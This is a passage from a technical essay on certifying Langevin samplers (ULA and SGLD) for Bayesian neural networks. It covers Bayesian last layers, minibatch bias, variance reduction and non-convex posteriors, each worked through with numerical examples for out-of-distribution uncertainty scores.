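where $\bar\mu_n$ is the average of the distributions $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$. The guarantee therefore applies to an iterate picked at random from the run, and not to the last one. In total variation it leads to $d^3/\varepsilon^4$ steps from the minimum of $V$, or $d/\varepsilon^4$ from a warm start. Compared with the $d/\varepsilon^2$ of the strongly log-concave case, $d^3/\varepsilon^4$ is larger by a factor of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$. For 1,000 weights and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that factor is a hundred million. None of these three results gives a rate in $W_2$.

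If the training loss is convex, a Gaussian prior avoids the problem because it adds its precision $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, so $\alpha$ is at least $\lambda$. Bayesian logistic regression with such a prior meets both curvature bounds for this reason. With a very weak prior, though, $\lambda$ may be the only lower bound available, and the number of steps the guarantee requires then grows in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

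## From accurate weights to an accurate score: the case that works

Bayesian logistic regression meets the conditions of the ULA theorem, so it is a good test case for premise 4, that a small error in the distribution of the weights means a small error in the score. It also describes the last layer of a neural network if a developer trains the network, freezes every other layer, and treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. This setup, called a Bayesian last layer, is logistic regression on the features that the frozen layers compute.

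### The curvature of logistic regression

With two classes, the model gives an input with feature vector $x$ the probability $\sigma(w^\top x)$ of belonging to class 1, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Let the prior be a bell curve centred on zero with precision $\lambda$ for every weight. The potential is then

$$V(w) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{w^\top x_i}\big) - y_i\,w^\top x_i\Big].$$

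Write $p_i = \sigma(w^\top x_i)$. The gradient of example $i$'s loss is $(p_i - y_i)\,x_i$, and the slope of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so differentiating again gives

$$\nabla^2 V(w) = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top.$$

No term in the sum can be negative in any direction, so the curvature is at least $\lambda$. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is at most 1/4, and the largest eigenvalue of $x_i x_i^\top$ is $\|x_i\|^2$. If every feature vector has length at most 1, it follows that

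$$\alpha \ge \lambda, \qquad \beta \le \lambda + \frac{N}{4}.$$

Dalalyan gets the same two numbers, after preconditioning, for a prior shaped to match the features. Without preconditioning, the bound on the condition number is multiplied by the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the features' second-moment matrix, which can be large when features are strongly correlated.

### A certificate with numbers

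Take 100 weights, 1,000 training examples and $\lambda = 1$. The curvature lies between 1 and 251, so $\kappa$ is at most 251. Let the permitted $W_2$ error be $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The formulas of Pedrotti and Whalley then prescribe a step size of

$$h = \frac{1}{251}\cdot\frac{0.1}{12\sqrt{100}} \approx 3.3\times10^{-6}.$$

A run that begins at the minimum of $V$, which gradient descent finds easily because $V$ is convex, starts within about $\sqrt{d/\alpha} = 10$ of its limit. The number of full-gradient steps that suffices is therefore

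$$251 \times 1{,}200 \times \ln(201) \approx 1.6 \text{ million}.$$

Much of this step count comes from using a worst-case $\beta$. The sum of the $x_i x_i^\top$ has an eigenvalue of 1,000 only if all the feature vectors have length 1 and lie along the same line. A developer can compute the largest eigenvalue $\nu$ of that sum and use $\beta = \lambda + \nu/4$ instead. For unit vectors pointing in random directions, $\nu$ is about 17, which lowers $\beta$ to about 5.3 and the step count to about 34,000. Features that share a large common component give a $\beta$ closer to the worst case.

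### From weights to predicted probabilities

The slope of $\sigma$ never exceeds 1/4. Moving the weights from $w$ to $w'$ therefore changes the predicted probability for $x$ by at most $\tfrac14\|x\|\,\|w-w'\|$. Now pair draws from the sampler's distribution $\mu_k$ with draws from the posterior $\pi$ as closely as possible and average over the pairs. With $p_\mu(x)$ and $p_\pi(x)$ for the two averaged predictions,

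$$|p_\mu(x) - p_\pi(x)| \;\le\; \frac{\|x\|}{4}\,W_2(\mu_k,\pi).$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.025 for an input of length 1 and 0.25 at length 10. At length 40 it reaches 1, which is uninformative because any two probabilities differ by at most 1. A small change in the weights tilts the boundary between the classes slightly, which moves it a long way at points far from the origin.

The training data all lie within distance 1 of the origin, so this certificate weakens as inputs move away from the data. Length is only a rough guide to unfamiliarity, because an input of length 1 that points in a direction absent from the training set is also unfamiliar, but the bound for it is still 0.025.

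### A bound that is the same for every input

Total variation distance avoids the dependence on length. Each network's predicted probability lies between 0 and 1, so its averages under two distributions differ by at most their total variation distance, whatever the input. (Durmus and Moulines define the distance as twice the quantity used here, so their bounds have to be halved.)

The price depends heavily on the theorem. Dalalyan's 2014 result requires about $2.5\times10^{13}$ steps to bring the total variation distance down to 0.1 in this example. The one-step inequality of Durmus and colleagues from 2018 does far better. Run $m$ steps, then pick one of the next $n$ iterates at random. The distribution $\bar\mu$ of that iterate satisfies

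$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar\mu\,\|\,\pi) \;\le\; \frac{(1-\alpha h)^m\, W_2^2(\mu_0,\pi) + 2\kappa d h}{2hn} + \beta d h.$$

With $h = 5\times10^{-7}$, $m$ = 18 million and $n$ = 6 million, the two terms are about 0.006 and 0.013. Applying Pinsker's inequality to their sum gives a total variation bound just under 0.1. The run takes at most 24 million steps, about 15 times as many as the $W_2$ certificate requires. Matching the 0.025 that $W_2$ guarantees at length 1 would take roughly 460 million steps.

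### From probabilities to uncertainty scores

Predictive entropy depends only on the averaged probability. If two probabilities differ by at most $\delta \le 1/2$, their entropies differ by at most the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\delta$:

$$|H(p)-H(q)| \;\le\; -\delta\log_2\delta - (1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta).$$

With $K$ classes, and $\delta$ now the total variation distance between the two predictions, the bound gains a term $\delta\log_2(K-1)$. An error of 0.025 in a two-class probability can change the entropy by up to 0.17 bits, because the entropy curve is steep near 0 and 1. If the computed probability is 0.5, where the curve is flat, the same error changes the entropy by only 0.002 bits. If it is 0.9, the exact entropy lies between 0.38 and 0.54 bits. A developer who converts each input's probability interval into an entropy interval gets much tighter guarantees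 than the general formula gives.

Bounding the error in mutual information also requires bounding the error in the average entropy of the individual networks. The entropy of one network's output changes by at most $0.33\,\|x\|$ bits per unit change in the weights, which adds up to about 0.03 bits of error for an input of length 1. Total variation distance also bounds the error in this term, since two-class entropy lies between 0 and 1 bit.

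An artificial case shows how the two kinds of guarantee compare. Suppose the training features have no component at all in some direction. The data then say nothing about the weight in that direction, and its posterior is the prior, a bell curve with variance 1. For an input pointing that way the exact predictive probability is 0.5. As the input gets longer, the sampled networks become more certain of opposite answers and the mutual information rises. (Whether real unfamiliar inputs produce high exact scores is the subject of premise 5.)

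| Length of input | Exact mutual information (bits) | Possible error if $W_2 \le 0.1$ | Possible error if TV $\le 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 0.95 | no guarantee | 0.13 |

With a threshold of 0.5 bits, the exact posterior flags the input of length 10. Under the $W_2$ certificate, the sampler's score could be as low as 0.30, so the sampler might not flag it. Under the total variation certificate, the score is at least 0.68. For inputs near the training data, however, the $W_2$ run, which takes less computation, gives the tighter bound.

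### Averaging a limited number of networks

The quantities so far are averages over the sampler's whole distribution, but a developer has only $M$ networks. If the draws are independent, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the additional error in the predicted probability $\hat p(x)$:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p(x) - p_\mu(x)| \ge s\big) \;\le\; 2e^{-2Ms^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5 percent gives $s \approx 0.25$ for 30 networks and 0.04 for 1,000. These values hold for one input at a time. To cover 10,000 inputs at once with the same 1,000 networks, $s$ has to rise to 0.08.

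Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible variation in the networks' outputs. On a familiar input where the networks nearly agree, 30 of them may be enough. But where half of them output almost 0 and half almost 1, the typical 95 percent error with 30 networks is still about 0.18, and the flag depends on those inputs. Mutual information computed from a finite sample is also too low on average, because entropy is concave, so a small sample tends to suppress flags.

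The sampler's error and the averaging error add up. For example, a flag with a predictive entropy threshold of 0.5 bits marks inputs whose predicted probability is between 0.11 and 0.89. With this threshold, an input of length 1, and a sampler error of 0.025, each of the following guarantees holds with a probability of at least 95 percent.

| Networks | Total error in probability | Flag guaranteed if exact entropy is above | No flag guaranteed if exact entropy is below |
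|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.27 | 0.96 bits | never guaranteed |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.68 bits | 0.25 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.61 bits | 0.37 bits |

When the exact score lies between the two limits, the computed flag may differ from the exact posterior's flag. With 30 networks the guarantee is close to useless, and some of the applications described earlier use fewer.

A thousand independent runs of 1.6 million steps each take 1.6 billion full-gradient steps in total, or about 34 million with the tighter value of $\beta$. This is feasible for a model with 100 weights.

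### Sampling only the last layer of a network

In *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification*, Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to image classifiers. They trained a network normally, recorded the features entering its last layer, and ran SGLD on that layer alone. They point out that the layer's posterior is strongly log-concave under a Gaussian prior. SGLD on all the weights tended to diverge unless the learning rate was very small, but they saw no such instability on the last layer.

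To test detection, they trained on half of a data set's classes and used the other half as OOD inputs. The table shows how often the best confidence score they tried was higher for a random familiar image than for a random unfamiliar one.

| Data set | SGLD, last layer | SGLD, all layers | Single trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 91.8% | 94.1% | 88.6% |
| Colour photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 79.4% | 79.0% | 78.9% |
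| Colour photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 72.8% | 71.3% | 71.5% |

Sampling the last layer helped on the digits, but on the photographs it improved on a single network without sampling by only about one percentage point or less. These figures come from one run of each method.

The theorem does not certify those runs either, though the samples may well have been good. Brosse and colleagues trained their ten-class photograph network on 50,000 images, and its last layer has 5,130 weights, including one constant per class. With ten classes, the curvature bound becomes $\lambda + N/2$ for features of length at most 1. Even if the features were that short, the theorem would require about 1.6 billion steps, each using the entire training set. The runs made at most 1,000 passes through the data in minibatches of 128, or about 390,000 steps, and many iterates were kept from a single run.

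When the last layer performs regression with Gaussian noise, no sampler is needed, because the posterior is Gaussian and a formula gives its exact mean and variance. Langevin sampling is useful for classification, where no such formula exists.

### Uncertainty about the features

A Bayesian last layer treats the features as known, even though the network learned them from the same labels used to fit that layer. Brosse and colleagues concede that the Bayesian theory may not hold exactly for this two-stage procedure. A certificate for the last layer therefore applies to the posterior given these features, not to the posterior over all the network's weights.

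This matters for flags because the score depends on an input only through its features. If the frozen layers give a photograph of a street sign the same feature vector as a photograph of a truck, every possible last layer gives the two pictures the same output. The exact posterior then assigns them the same score, and no amount of sampling can separate them. This failure is called feature collapse, and *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis, Spadon and colleagues, 2026) states that diversity among last layers cannot undo it.

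Their experiments show how much the features matter. They trained two networks, one small and one stronger, on five classes of colour photographs, froze them, and fitted 32 last layers to each, starting from different random weights. They then used mutual information to tell the familiar photographs from pictures of house numbers. The same method succeeded 70 percent of the time with the small network's features and 85 percent of the time with the stronger network's.

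Gillis and colleagues also warn that last layers trained side by side can converge to nearly the same function, which removes the disagreement that mutual information measures. Langevin sampling is partly protected against this because its noise keeps the weights as spread out as the posterior requires. Gillis and colleagues instead add a penalty that pushes the last layers' internal activations apart. On the strongest network, detection of the house numbers was 94.6 percent with this penalty, compared with 92.2 percent with a penalty on the weights. But the spread it creates depends on the strength of the penalty, so it is not an estimate of the posterior's spread.

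Researchers disagree about how much a last layer misses in practice. In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) compared the last layer with a linearised version of the whole network, in which the output changes in proportion to small changes in any of the weights. Across image classifiers of increasing size, neither was consistently better at detecting OOD inputs or errors. On a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the linearised network separated correct from incorrect predictions 84 percent of the time and the last layer 82 percent, a difference within the variation between runs. The last layer took a tenth of the time. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty lies mostly in how a network uses its features.

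Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, hold that last layers underestimate epistemic uncertainty because they ignore the earlier layers. Their correction rescales the last-layer features to account for the other weights, and they prove that it never lowers the predictive variance. Higher variance everywhere would not improve detection by itself, since detection depends on which inputs score higher than others. In their tests, however, the ranking improved too:

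| Familiar inputs | OOD inputs | Last layer | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wines | White wines | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The gain is many times its standard error on the wine data but only slightly larger than the standard errors on the photographs, so the photograph results are compatible with the small differences Wilson and colleagues found.

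Both papers approximate the network around a single trained solution, so neither comparison tests sampled networks that have learned substantially different features. Deep ensembles provide this variety by training several complete networks from different starting points, and they were the strongest method overall in the image tests of Wilson and colleagues where training them was feasible. A developer who wants the same variety from a sampler has to sample all the weights, but the potential then loses the convexity that made the certificate possible.

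## What minibatch gradients do to the guarantee

Full-gradient steps on all the weights of a network take a lot of computation, so practitioners usually run SGLD with minibatches instead. The ULA bounds are for a different sampler, so premise 2, that the sampler in use is the one in the theorem, fails for them. A Gaussian target meets both curvature bounds, so it can be used to isolate the effect of the minibatches. SGLD's long-run error on this target has an exact formula.

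### The stationary variance on a bell curve

Suppose the data are $N$ numbers $y_i$, each equal to an unknown weight $w$ plus noise of variance 1, and the prior is flat. The gradient of example $i$'s loss is $w - y_i$, and the posterior is a bell curve around the average $\bar y$ with precision $N$. A minibatch of $n$ examples, drawn with replacement, gives the full gradient plus an error $\zeta$:

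$$\widehat{\nabla V}(w) = N(w-\bar y) + \zeta, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\zeta) = \frac{N^2\sigma^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the $y_i$. The usual step size is $\eta/N$ with a fixed $\eta$. Writing $u_k$ for the distance $w_k - \bar y$, each step is

$$u_{k+1} = (1-\eta)\,u_k - \frac{\eta}{N}\,\zeta_{k+1} + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{N}}\,Z_{k+1}.$$

As for ULA, the settled variance $s^2$ solves $s^2 = (1-\eta)^2 s^2 + 2\eta/N + \eta^2\sigma^2/n$, which gives

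$$s^2 = \frac1N\cdot\frac{2+\eta N\sigma^2/n}{2-\eta}.$$

Without the $\sigma^2$ term, this is the ULA variance from earlier. *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh, 2015) derives the equivalent formula for a model with a Gaussian prior and shows that the mean stays correct, although the samples spread too widely.

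With 50,000 examples, minibatches of 100, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the variance is $52/1.9 \approx 27$ times too large. At each step, the minibatch error adds 25 times as much variance as the Gaussian noise that the algorithm injects. In the table, only $N$ varies.

| Training examples | Posterior standard deviation | SGLD standard deviation | Variance too large by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
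| 100 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.040 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 6.3 |
| 50,000 | 0.0045 | 0.023 | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.023 | 527 |

More data make the posterior narrower, but SGLD's spread levels off at about 0.023.

A smaller step size reduces the excess variance. To bring the variance within 10 percent of the truth for 50,000 examples, SGLD needs $\eta$ of about 0.0004, whereas ULA achieves the same accuracy with $\eta = 0.18$. SGLD then needs about 500 times as many steps, and each step reads one five-hundredth of the data, so the total amount of data read is about the same.

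Vollmer and colleagues also tried injecting less Gaussian noise to compensate for the minibatch noise. On 1,000 data points with minibatches of 200, this brought the bias close to that of full gradients. The correction works only while the minibatch noise is smaller than the Gaussian noise. In the example with 50,000 data points, their formula would increase the error from a factor of 27 to about 166.

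### Which scores the extra variance changes

SGLD widens the posterior unevenly. Minibatch noise comes from differences between the gradients of training examples, and these gradients do not differ in directions where the training features have no component. If the widening were equal in every direction, scores would rise on all inputs, and a threshold set on familiar inputs would largely compensate.

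Let $a$ be the curvature that the data contribute in some direction and $\lambda$ the prior's precision. If the labels really follow the model, and the noise varies little with the weights, the variance in that direction is too large by a factor of about

$$\frac{2+\eta a/n}{2-\eta(a+\lambda)/N}.$$

This is again 27 for a well-covered direction with $a = N$ and almost exactly 1 for a direction absent from the data. SGLD therefore exaggerates the disagreement between networks mainly on familiar inputs.

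A run of ordinary length also tends to understate the disagreement on unfamiliar inputs. In a direction absent from the data, only the prior acts on the weight, pulling it towards the prior's centre. With $\lambda = 1$ and a step size of $0.1/50{,}000$, this pull covers only 1/500,000 of the remaining distance to the centre at each step. A run that starts at the minimum of $V$ and makes 100 passes through the data, or 50,000 steps, reaches only 18 percent of the correct variance in that direction.

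In this example, a two-class classifier's log-odds are normally distributed across the sampled networks. Under the exact posterior, they have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for a familiar input, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 for an unfamiliar input that points in an absent direction. The mutual information, in bits, is as follows.

| Input | Exact posterior | SGLD, fully converged | SGLD after 100 passes |
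|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

The unfamiliar input scores several hundred times higher than the familiar one under the exact posterior, but only about four times higher after 100 passes of SGLD. Predictive entropy changes less, rising from 0.28 to 0.37 bits on the familiar input and staying at 1 bit on the unfamiliar one.

### SGLD compared with plain stochastic gradient descent

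Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, proved that the problem also occurs for non-Gaussian distributions. They assume that each example's loss is convex, with second, third and fourth derivatives bounded independently of $N$. They also assume that the full potential is strongly convex, with a constant $\alpha$ proportional to $N$. The step size is $\eta/N$, as in practice.

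Under these assumptions SGLD ends up close to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary training algorithm, which uses the same minibatches but injects no Gaussian noise. The proof runs the two algorithms side by side on identical minibatches. Only the injected noise can drive them apart. It adds $2\gamma d$ to the mean-square gap at each step of size $\gamma$, while the convexity of the losses removes at least a fraction $\alpha\gamma$ of the gap. The two effects balance at

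$$W_2^2(\pi_{\mathrm{SGLD}},\,\pi_{\mathrm{SGD}}) \;\le\; \frac{2d}{\alpha},$$

which shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. In the bell-curve example with 50,000 examples, SGD without any injected noise already has 96 percent of SGLD's variance. The spread of the sampled weights then mostly reflects the learning rate and the minibatch size. Doubling the minibatch would nearly halve the variance, although the posterior would be the same.

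SGD's distribution need not be close to the posterior, and Brosse and colleagues show that SGLD's distribution is not close to it for linear regression. Their theorem covers a model with one weight $\theta$, a Gaussian prior, labels $y_i$ equal to $\theta x_i$ plus Gaussian noise, and inputs whose mean square stays bounded away from zero. The $W_2$ distance between SGLD's stationary distribution and the posterior then stays above a positive constant as $N$ grows.

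The reason is that at the best-fitting value $\theta^*$ the gradients of the examples and the prior sum to zero without each being zero. Each example's gradient is proportional to $(\theta^* x_i - y_i)\,x_i$, which is zero only if the fitted line passes through that data point or $x_i$ is zero. The minibatch estimate multiplies the sampled gradients by $N/n$, and the step size is proportional to $1/N$, so their effect on a step does not shrink as the data set grows. A model that fitted every training example exactly would have far less of this noise near its optimum.

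In the same setting, ULA's distance from the posterior falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, but so does the posterior's width. In units of that width, ULA's error on the bell curve stays at 0.026, while SGLD's grows from 4.2 at 50,000 examples to 22 at a million.

Brosse and colleagues ran simulations that agreed with the theory. In logistic regression with two weights, they measured the distance from the average of the sampled weights to the minimum of $V$. This distance fell in proportion to $1/N$ for ULA but levelled off for SGLD and SGD, so the mean of the samples is also wrong outside the Gaussian case.

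They also work out that repairing plain SGLD requires $a + b = 2$, where the minibatch size grows like $N^a$ and the step size shrinks like $N^{-b}$. One can keep the minibatch size fixed and use steps of order $1/N^2$, or keep the usual step size and use a fixed share of the data in each minibatch. Either way, the total computation is proportional to $N$, as it is for ULA.

### Shrinking steps and bounds for inexact gradients

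One answer is to shrink the step size during the run, as Welling and Teh's original algorithm does. The variance from the minibatch error falls with the square of the step size, while the variance from the injected noise falls only in proportion to it. According to Vollmer and colleagues, Teh, Thiery and Vollmer proved in 2014 that suitably weighted averages over such a run converge to the posterior's averages. The error falls at best like $K^{-1/3}$ after $K$ steps, compared with $K^{-1/2}$ for ordinary Monte Carlo averages. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold takes a thousand times as many steps instead of a hundred.

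The best rate requires steps that shrink like $k^{-1/3}$. Starting from $\eta = 0.1$ in the bell-curve example, $\eta$ reaches 0.0004 only after about 16 million steps, or 31,000 passes through the data. Schedules that shrink $\eta$ faster reach that value sooner, but Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, point out that the sampler explores more slowly as its steps vanish. The convergence result also applies only in the limit and doesn't give the error after a stated number of steps.

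For a fixed step size, nonasymptotic bounds do exist. Dalalyan and Karagulyan (2017), in *User-friendly guarantees for the Langevin Monte Carlo with inaccurate gradient*, extended the $W_2$ theory to gradients with both systematic and random errors. Paulin and Whalley (2026), in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient sampling methods via Gaussian convolution inequalities*, restate the result for SGLD. Apart from constants, the bias is at most

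$$\frac{\beta\sqrt{hd}}{\alpha} + \sigma_2\sqrt{\frac{h}{\alpha}},$$

where $\sigma_2$ is the root-mean-square size of the gradient error. Premise 2 can therefore be repaired by replacing the ULA theorem with one for SGLD, but the new term is large. The variance of the gradient error normally grows like $N^2$.

In a companion paper of October 2026, Paulin and Whalley sharpened the bound to

$$\sqrt\alpha\,W_2(\tilde\pi_h,\pi) \;\le\; 12h\beta\sqrt d + \min\!\Big(\frac{h\sigma_4^2}{2},\;\sqrt{2h}\,\sigma_2\Big),$$

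where $\tilde\pi_h$ is SGLD's stationary distribution and $\sigma_4^4$ is the average fourth power of the gradient error. For the bell curve with 50,000 examples and $\eta = 0.1$, it allows an error of 11 posterior standard deviations, and the true error is 4.2. The certificate is valid but useless at that step size.

To certify an error of 0.1 posterior standard deviations with Gaussian gradient noise, the theorem requires $\eta \approx 0.0001$ and about 55,000 steps starting from the posterior mean, or 110 passes through the data. The corresponding ULA theorem requires about 365 passes. SGLD's apparent advantage comes from the constants in the two proofs, since the two algorithms are about equal under the exact variance formulas.

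The first term in the minimum, which shrinks in proportion to $h$, requires a bound on the fourth moment. Paulin and Whalley show why by constructing a gradient error that is almost always zero but occasionally very large. Making the large errors rarer and larger still can leave the variance unchanged while the bias approaches order $\sqrt h$. A training set in which a few examples produce enormous gradients would have this kind of noise.

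Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about minibatches in *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. They compare how much computation full gradients and SGLD need to estimate the posterior average of a function to within $\varepsilon$. Full gradients need less computation only if $N$ is below about $1/\varepsilon$ and the minibatch is a small enough share of the data. SGLD needs less in almost all other cases.

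The difference lies mainly in how they measure accuracy. Their $\varepsilon$ is fixed in absolute terms while the posterior narrows. In the bell-curve example, the sampler whose variance is 27 times too large would pass at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, because its standard deviation is off by only 0.019. That may be accurate enough for an average prediction, but it is a poor standard for an uncertainty score, which measures the spread itself.

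### Control variates

The minibatch noise can also be reduced directly. Suppose gradient descent has found the minimum $w^*$ of the potential. The sampler can then estimate only how the gradient has changed since $w^*$:

$$\widehat{\nabla V}(w) = \nabla V(w^*) + \nabla\log p(w^*) - \nabla\log p(w) + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i\in B}\big[\nabla\ell_i(w)-\nabla\ell_i(w^*)\big],$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The estimate is still right on average, and the leftovers that caused the trouble in linear regression cancel. On the bell curve every bracket equals $w - w^*$, so all the noise disappears and the algorithm becomes ULA.

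More generally, a posterior draw lies at a distance of order $1/\sqrt N$ from $w^*$. The variance of the estimate then falls from order $N^2/n$ to order $N/n$, according to the review *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019). Brosse and colleagues prove that SGLD with this correction, started at the minimum, is as accurate as ULA up to constants. The computation it needs to reach an accuracy of order $1/\sqrt N$ does not grow with $N$, whereas ULA's grows in proportion to $N$. Finding the minimum beforehand takes time proportional to $N$, but the developer does this only once.

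*Control Variates for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2017) proves a similar result for strongly log-concave targets. These guarantees depend on the samples staying near $w^*$. According to the review, the corrected estimate can be much noisier than the plain one when the samples are far from $w^*$. A sampler that has to visit several distant solutions would need a new reference point for each.

Other methods update the reference during the run. In *On the Theory of Variance Reduction for Stochastic Gradient Monte Carlo*, Chatterji and colleagues (2018) analyse two of them, assuming smoothness, strong convexity and a bound on how fast the curvature changes. SAGA stores the latest gradient of every example, which can take 200 gigabytes for 50,000 examples and a million weights. SVRG stores a single reference point but must recompute the full gradient there at regular intervals. Chatterji and colleagues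 find that variance reduction helps when the required accuracy is high, but that plain SGLD is faster when a rough estimate is enough.

### Samplers designed around minibatches

SGLD normally draws each minibatch independently, so its gradient errors are independent too. If the sampler instead goes through the whole training set before repeating any example, the errors within a pass partly cancel. Shaw and Whalley (2025), in *Random Reshuffling for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, prove that this reduces the $W_2$ bias for smooth, strongly convex potentials.

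*Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (Paulin, Whalley and colleagues, 2025) goes through the minibatches in a random order and then in the reverse order. Its sampler uses kinetic Langevin dynamics, a variant that gives the weights a velocity. This symmetric order cancels more of the error, and the bias is of order $h^2\sqrt d$ if the third derivatives of the potential satisfy a suitable bound.

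The theorem requires the potential of each minibatch to be strongly convex, a stronger condition than convexity of the sum. Its constant also grows with the number of minibatches $m$, as $m^{5/2}$ in one version. With 500 minibatches that factor is about 5.6 million, so the $h^2$ rate is only useful at very small step sizes. For larger steps, the proven bound has a term of order $\sqrt h$.

Paulin and colleagues change the target distribution when they apply the method to neural networks. They add a quadratic penalty strong enough to make the potential convex near a trained solution, and they confine the weights to a box. They acknowledge that this local distribution can be far from the full posterior, and they combine runs around several solutions to approximate it better.

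Mensch and colleagues change the step so that each weight moves up or down by exactly $\sqrt{2\gamma}$, and the minibatch gradient affects only the probability of each direction. Gradient noise therefore cannot increase the size of the move. On the one-dimensional bell curve, this makes the stationary variance exactly right. With many weights, minibatch noise still causes errors in the correlations between them, but the bound on the total error is never worse than SGLD's.

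The probabilities have to lie between 0 and 1, which limits the step size. In the bell-curve example, $\eta$ must be at most about 0.0004 to allow for gradient errors of up to three standard deviations, the same value at which plain SGLD comes within 10 percent. Mensch and colleagues clip the probabilities instead of shrinking the step. They say clipping can introduce a bias, though they saw no serious effect in their experiments.

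Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, try to use the minibatch noise for sampling. In microcanonical dynamics, the weights move at constant speed and the gradient only changes their direction. In continuous time, random turning of any strength leaves the target distribution unchanged if it is equally strong in all directions, so minibatch noise could replace the injected noise altogether. They prove that this works when the minibatch noise is equally strong in all directions, and that when it is not, any distribution the sampler settles on is wrong.

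Real minibatch noise is usually unequal, for the reason given above: it is strong in directions that the data cover and weak elsewhere. Sommer and colleagues therefore rescale the weights to even it out. An exact rescaling needs the full covariance of the noise and a correction for how that covariance changes from place to place. They use a running estimate for each weight separately and leave the correction out. Their tests include a ten-dimensional Gaussian with artificial gradient noise, for which they report the squared bias in the second moments:

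| Gradient noise | SGLD | Microcanonical | Microcanonical, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Correlated between weights | 0.189 | 0.502 | 0.055 |

Rescaling helps considerably, but full gradients gave 0.0001. The theory covers the continuous-time process, so it gives no bound after a finite number of steps and cannot replace the ULA theorem in premise 1.

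### Adaptive step sizes

Optimisers for neural networks usually adjust the step size of each weight during training, and several samplers do the same. In *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods*, Rensmeyer and Niggemann (2025) examined such samplers that had been published with convergence theorems. They found that these samplers can be substantially biased even with full gradients and step sizes that shrink to zero, so larger minibatches or longer runs would not remove the bias.

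A single weight shows how such a bias can arise. Let the step size be $\gamma\,a(w)$, where $a$ depends on the current position. As $\gamma$ goes to zero, the sampler's distribution approaches

$$\frac{e^{-V(w)}}{a(w)}$$

up to a constant, instead of $e^{-V(w)}$. The sampler lingers where its steps are small. A region where the steps are half as long as elsewhere gets twice its proper weight relative to the rest. Adding the slope $a'(w)$, multiplied by $\gamma$, to each move restores the right distribution, but for a network this means differentiating the rule that sets the step sizes. For most of the algorithms they studied, Rensmeyer and Niggemann give a simple fix that restores convergence but requires more computation.

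## Why a neural network's posterior is neither log-concave nor smooth

Premise 3 is that a network's posterior meets the two curvature bounds that the theorems for ULA and SGLD assume. The posterior of a Bayesian last layer with a Gaussian prior meets both, because the class scores are linear in the weights. When two layers are uncertain, their weights multiply each other, and the posterior violates both bounds even in a network with two weights.

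### A network with two weights

Take the network $f(x) = abx$. The first layer multiplies the input by $a$, and the second multiplies the result by $b$. Suppose there is one training example, with input 1 and label 1. The label noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and each weight has a Gaussian prior with precision $\lambda$. Then

$$V(a,b) = \frac{(1-ab)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2), \qquad
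\nabla^2 V = \begin{pmatrix} \lambda + b^2/\sigma^2 & (2ab-1)/\sigma^2 \\ (2ab-1)/\sigma^2 & \lambda + a^2/\sigma^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the origin, the curvature is $\lambda + 1/\sigma^2$ in the direction $(1,-1)$ and $\lambda - 1/\sigma^2$ in the direction $(1,1)$. The second curvature is negative when $\lambda\sigma^2 < 1$, and $V$ is then not convex. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the two curvatures are 101 and $-99$.

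The origin is then a saddle between two valleys. Setting the gradient to zero gives one mode in each:

$$a = b = \pm\sqrt{1-\lambda\sigma^2},$$

or about $\pm 0.995$ in the example. Every path between the modes crosses a point where $ab = 0$, and the density there is at most $5\times10^{-22}$ of its value at the modes. A Langevin sampler that starts in one valley will in practice stay there.

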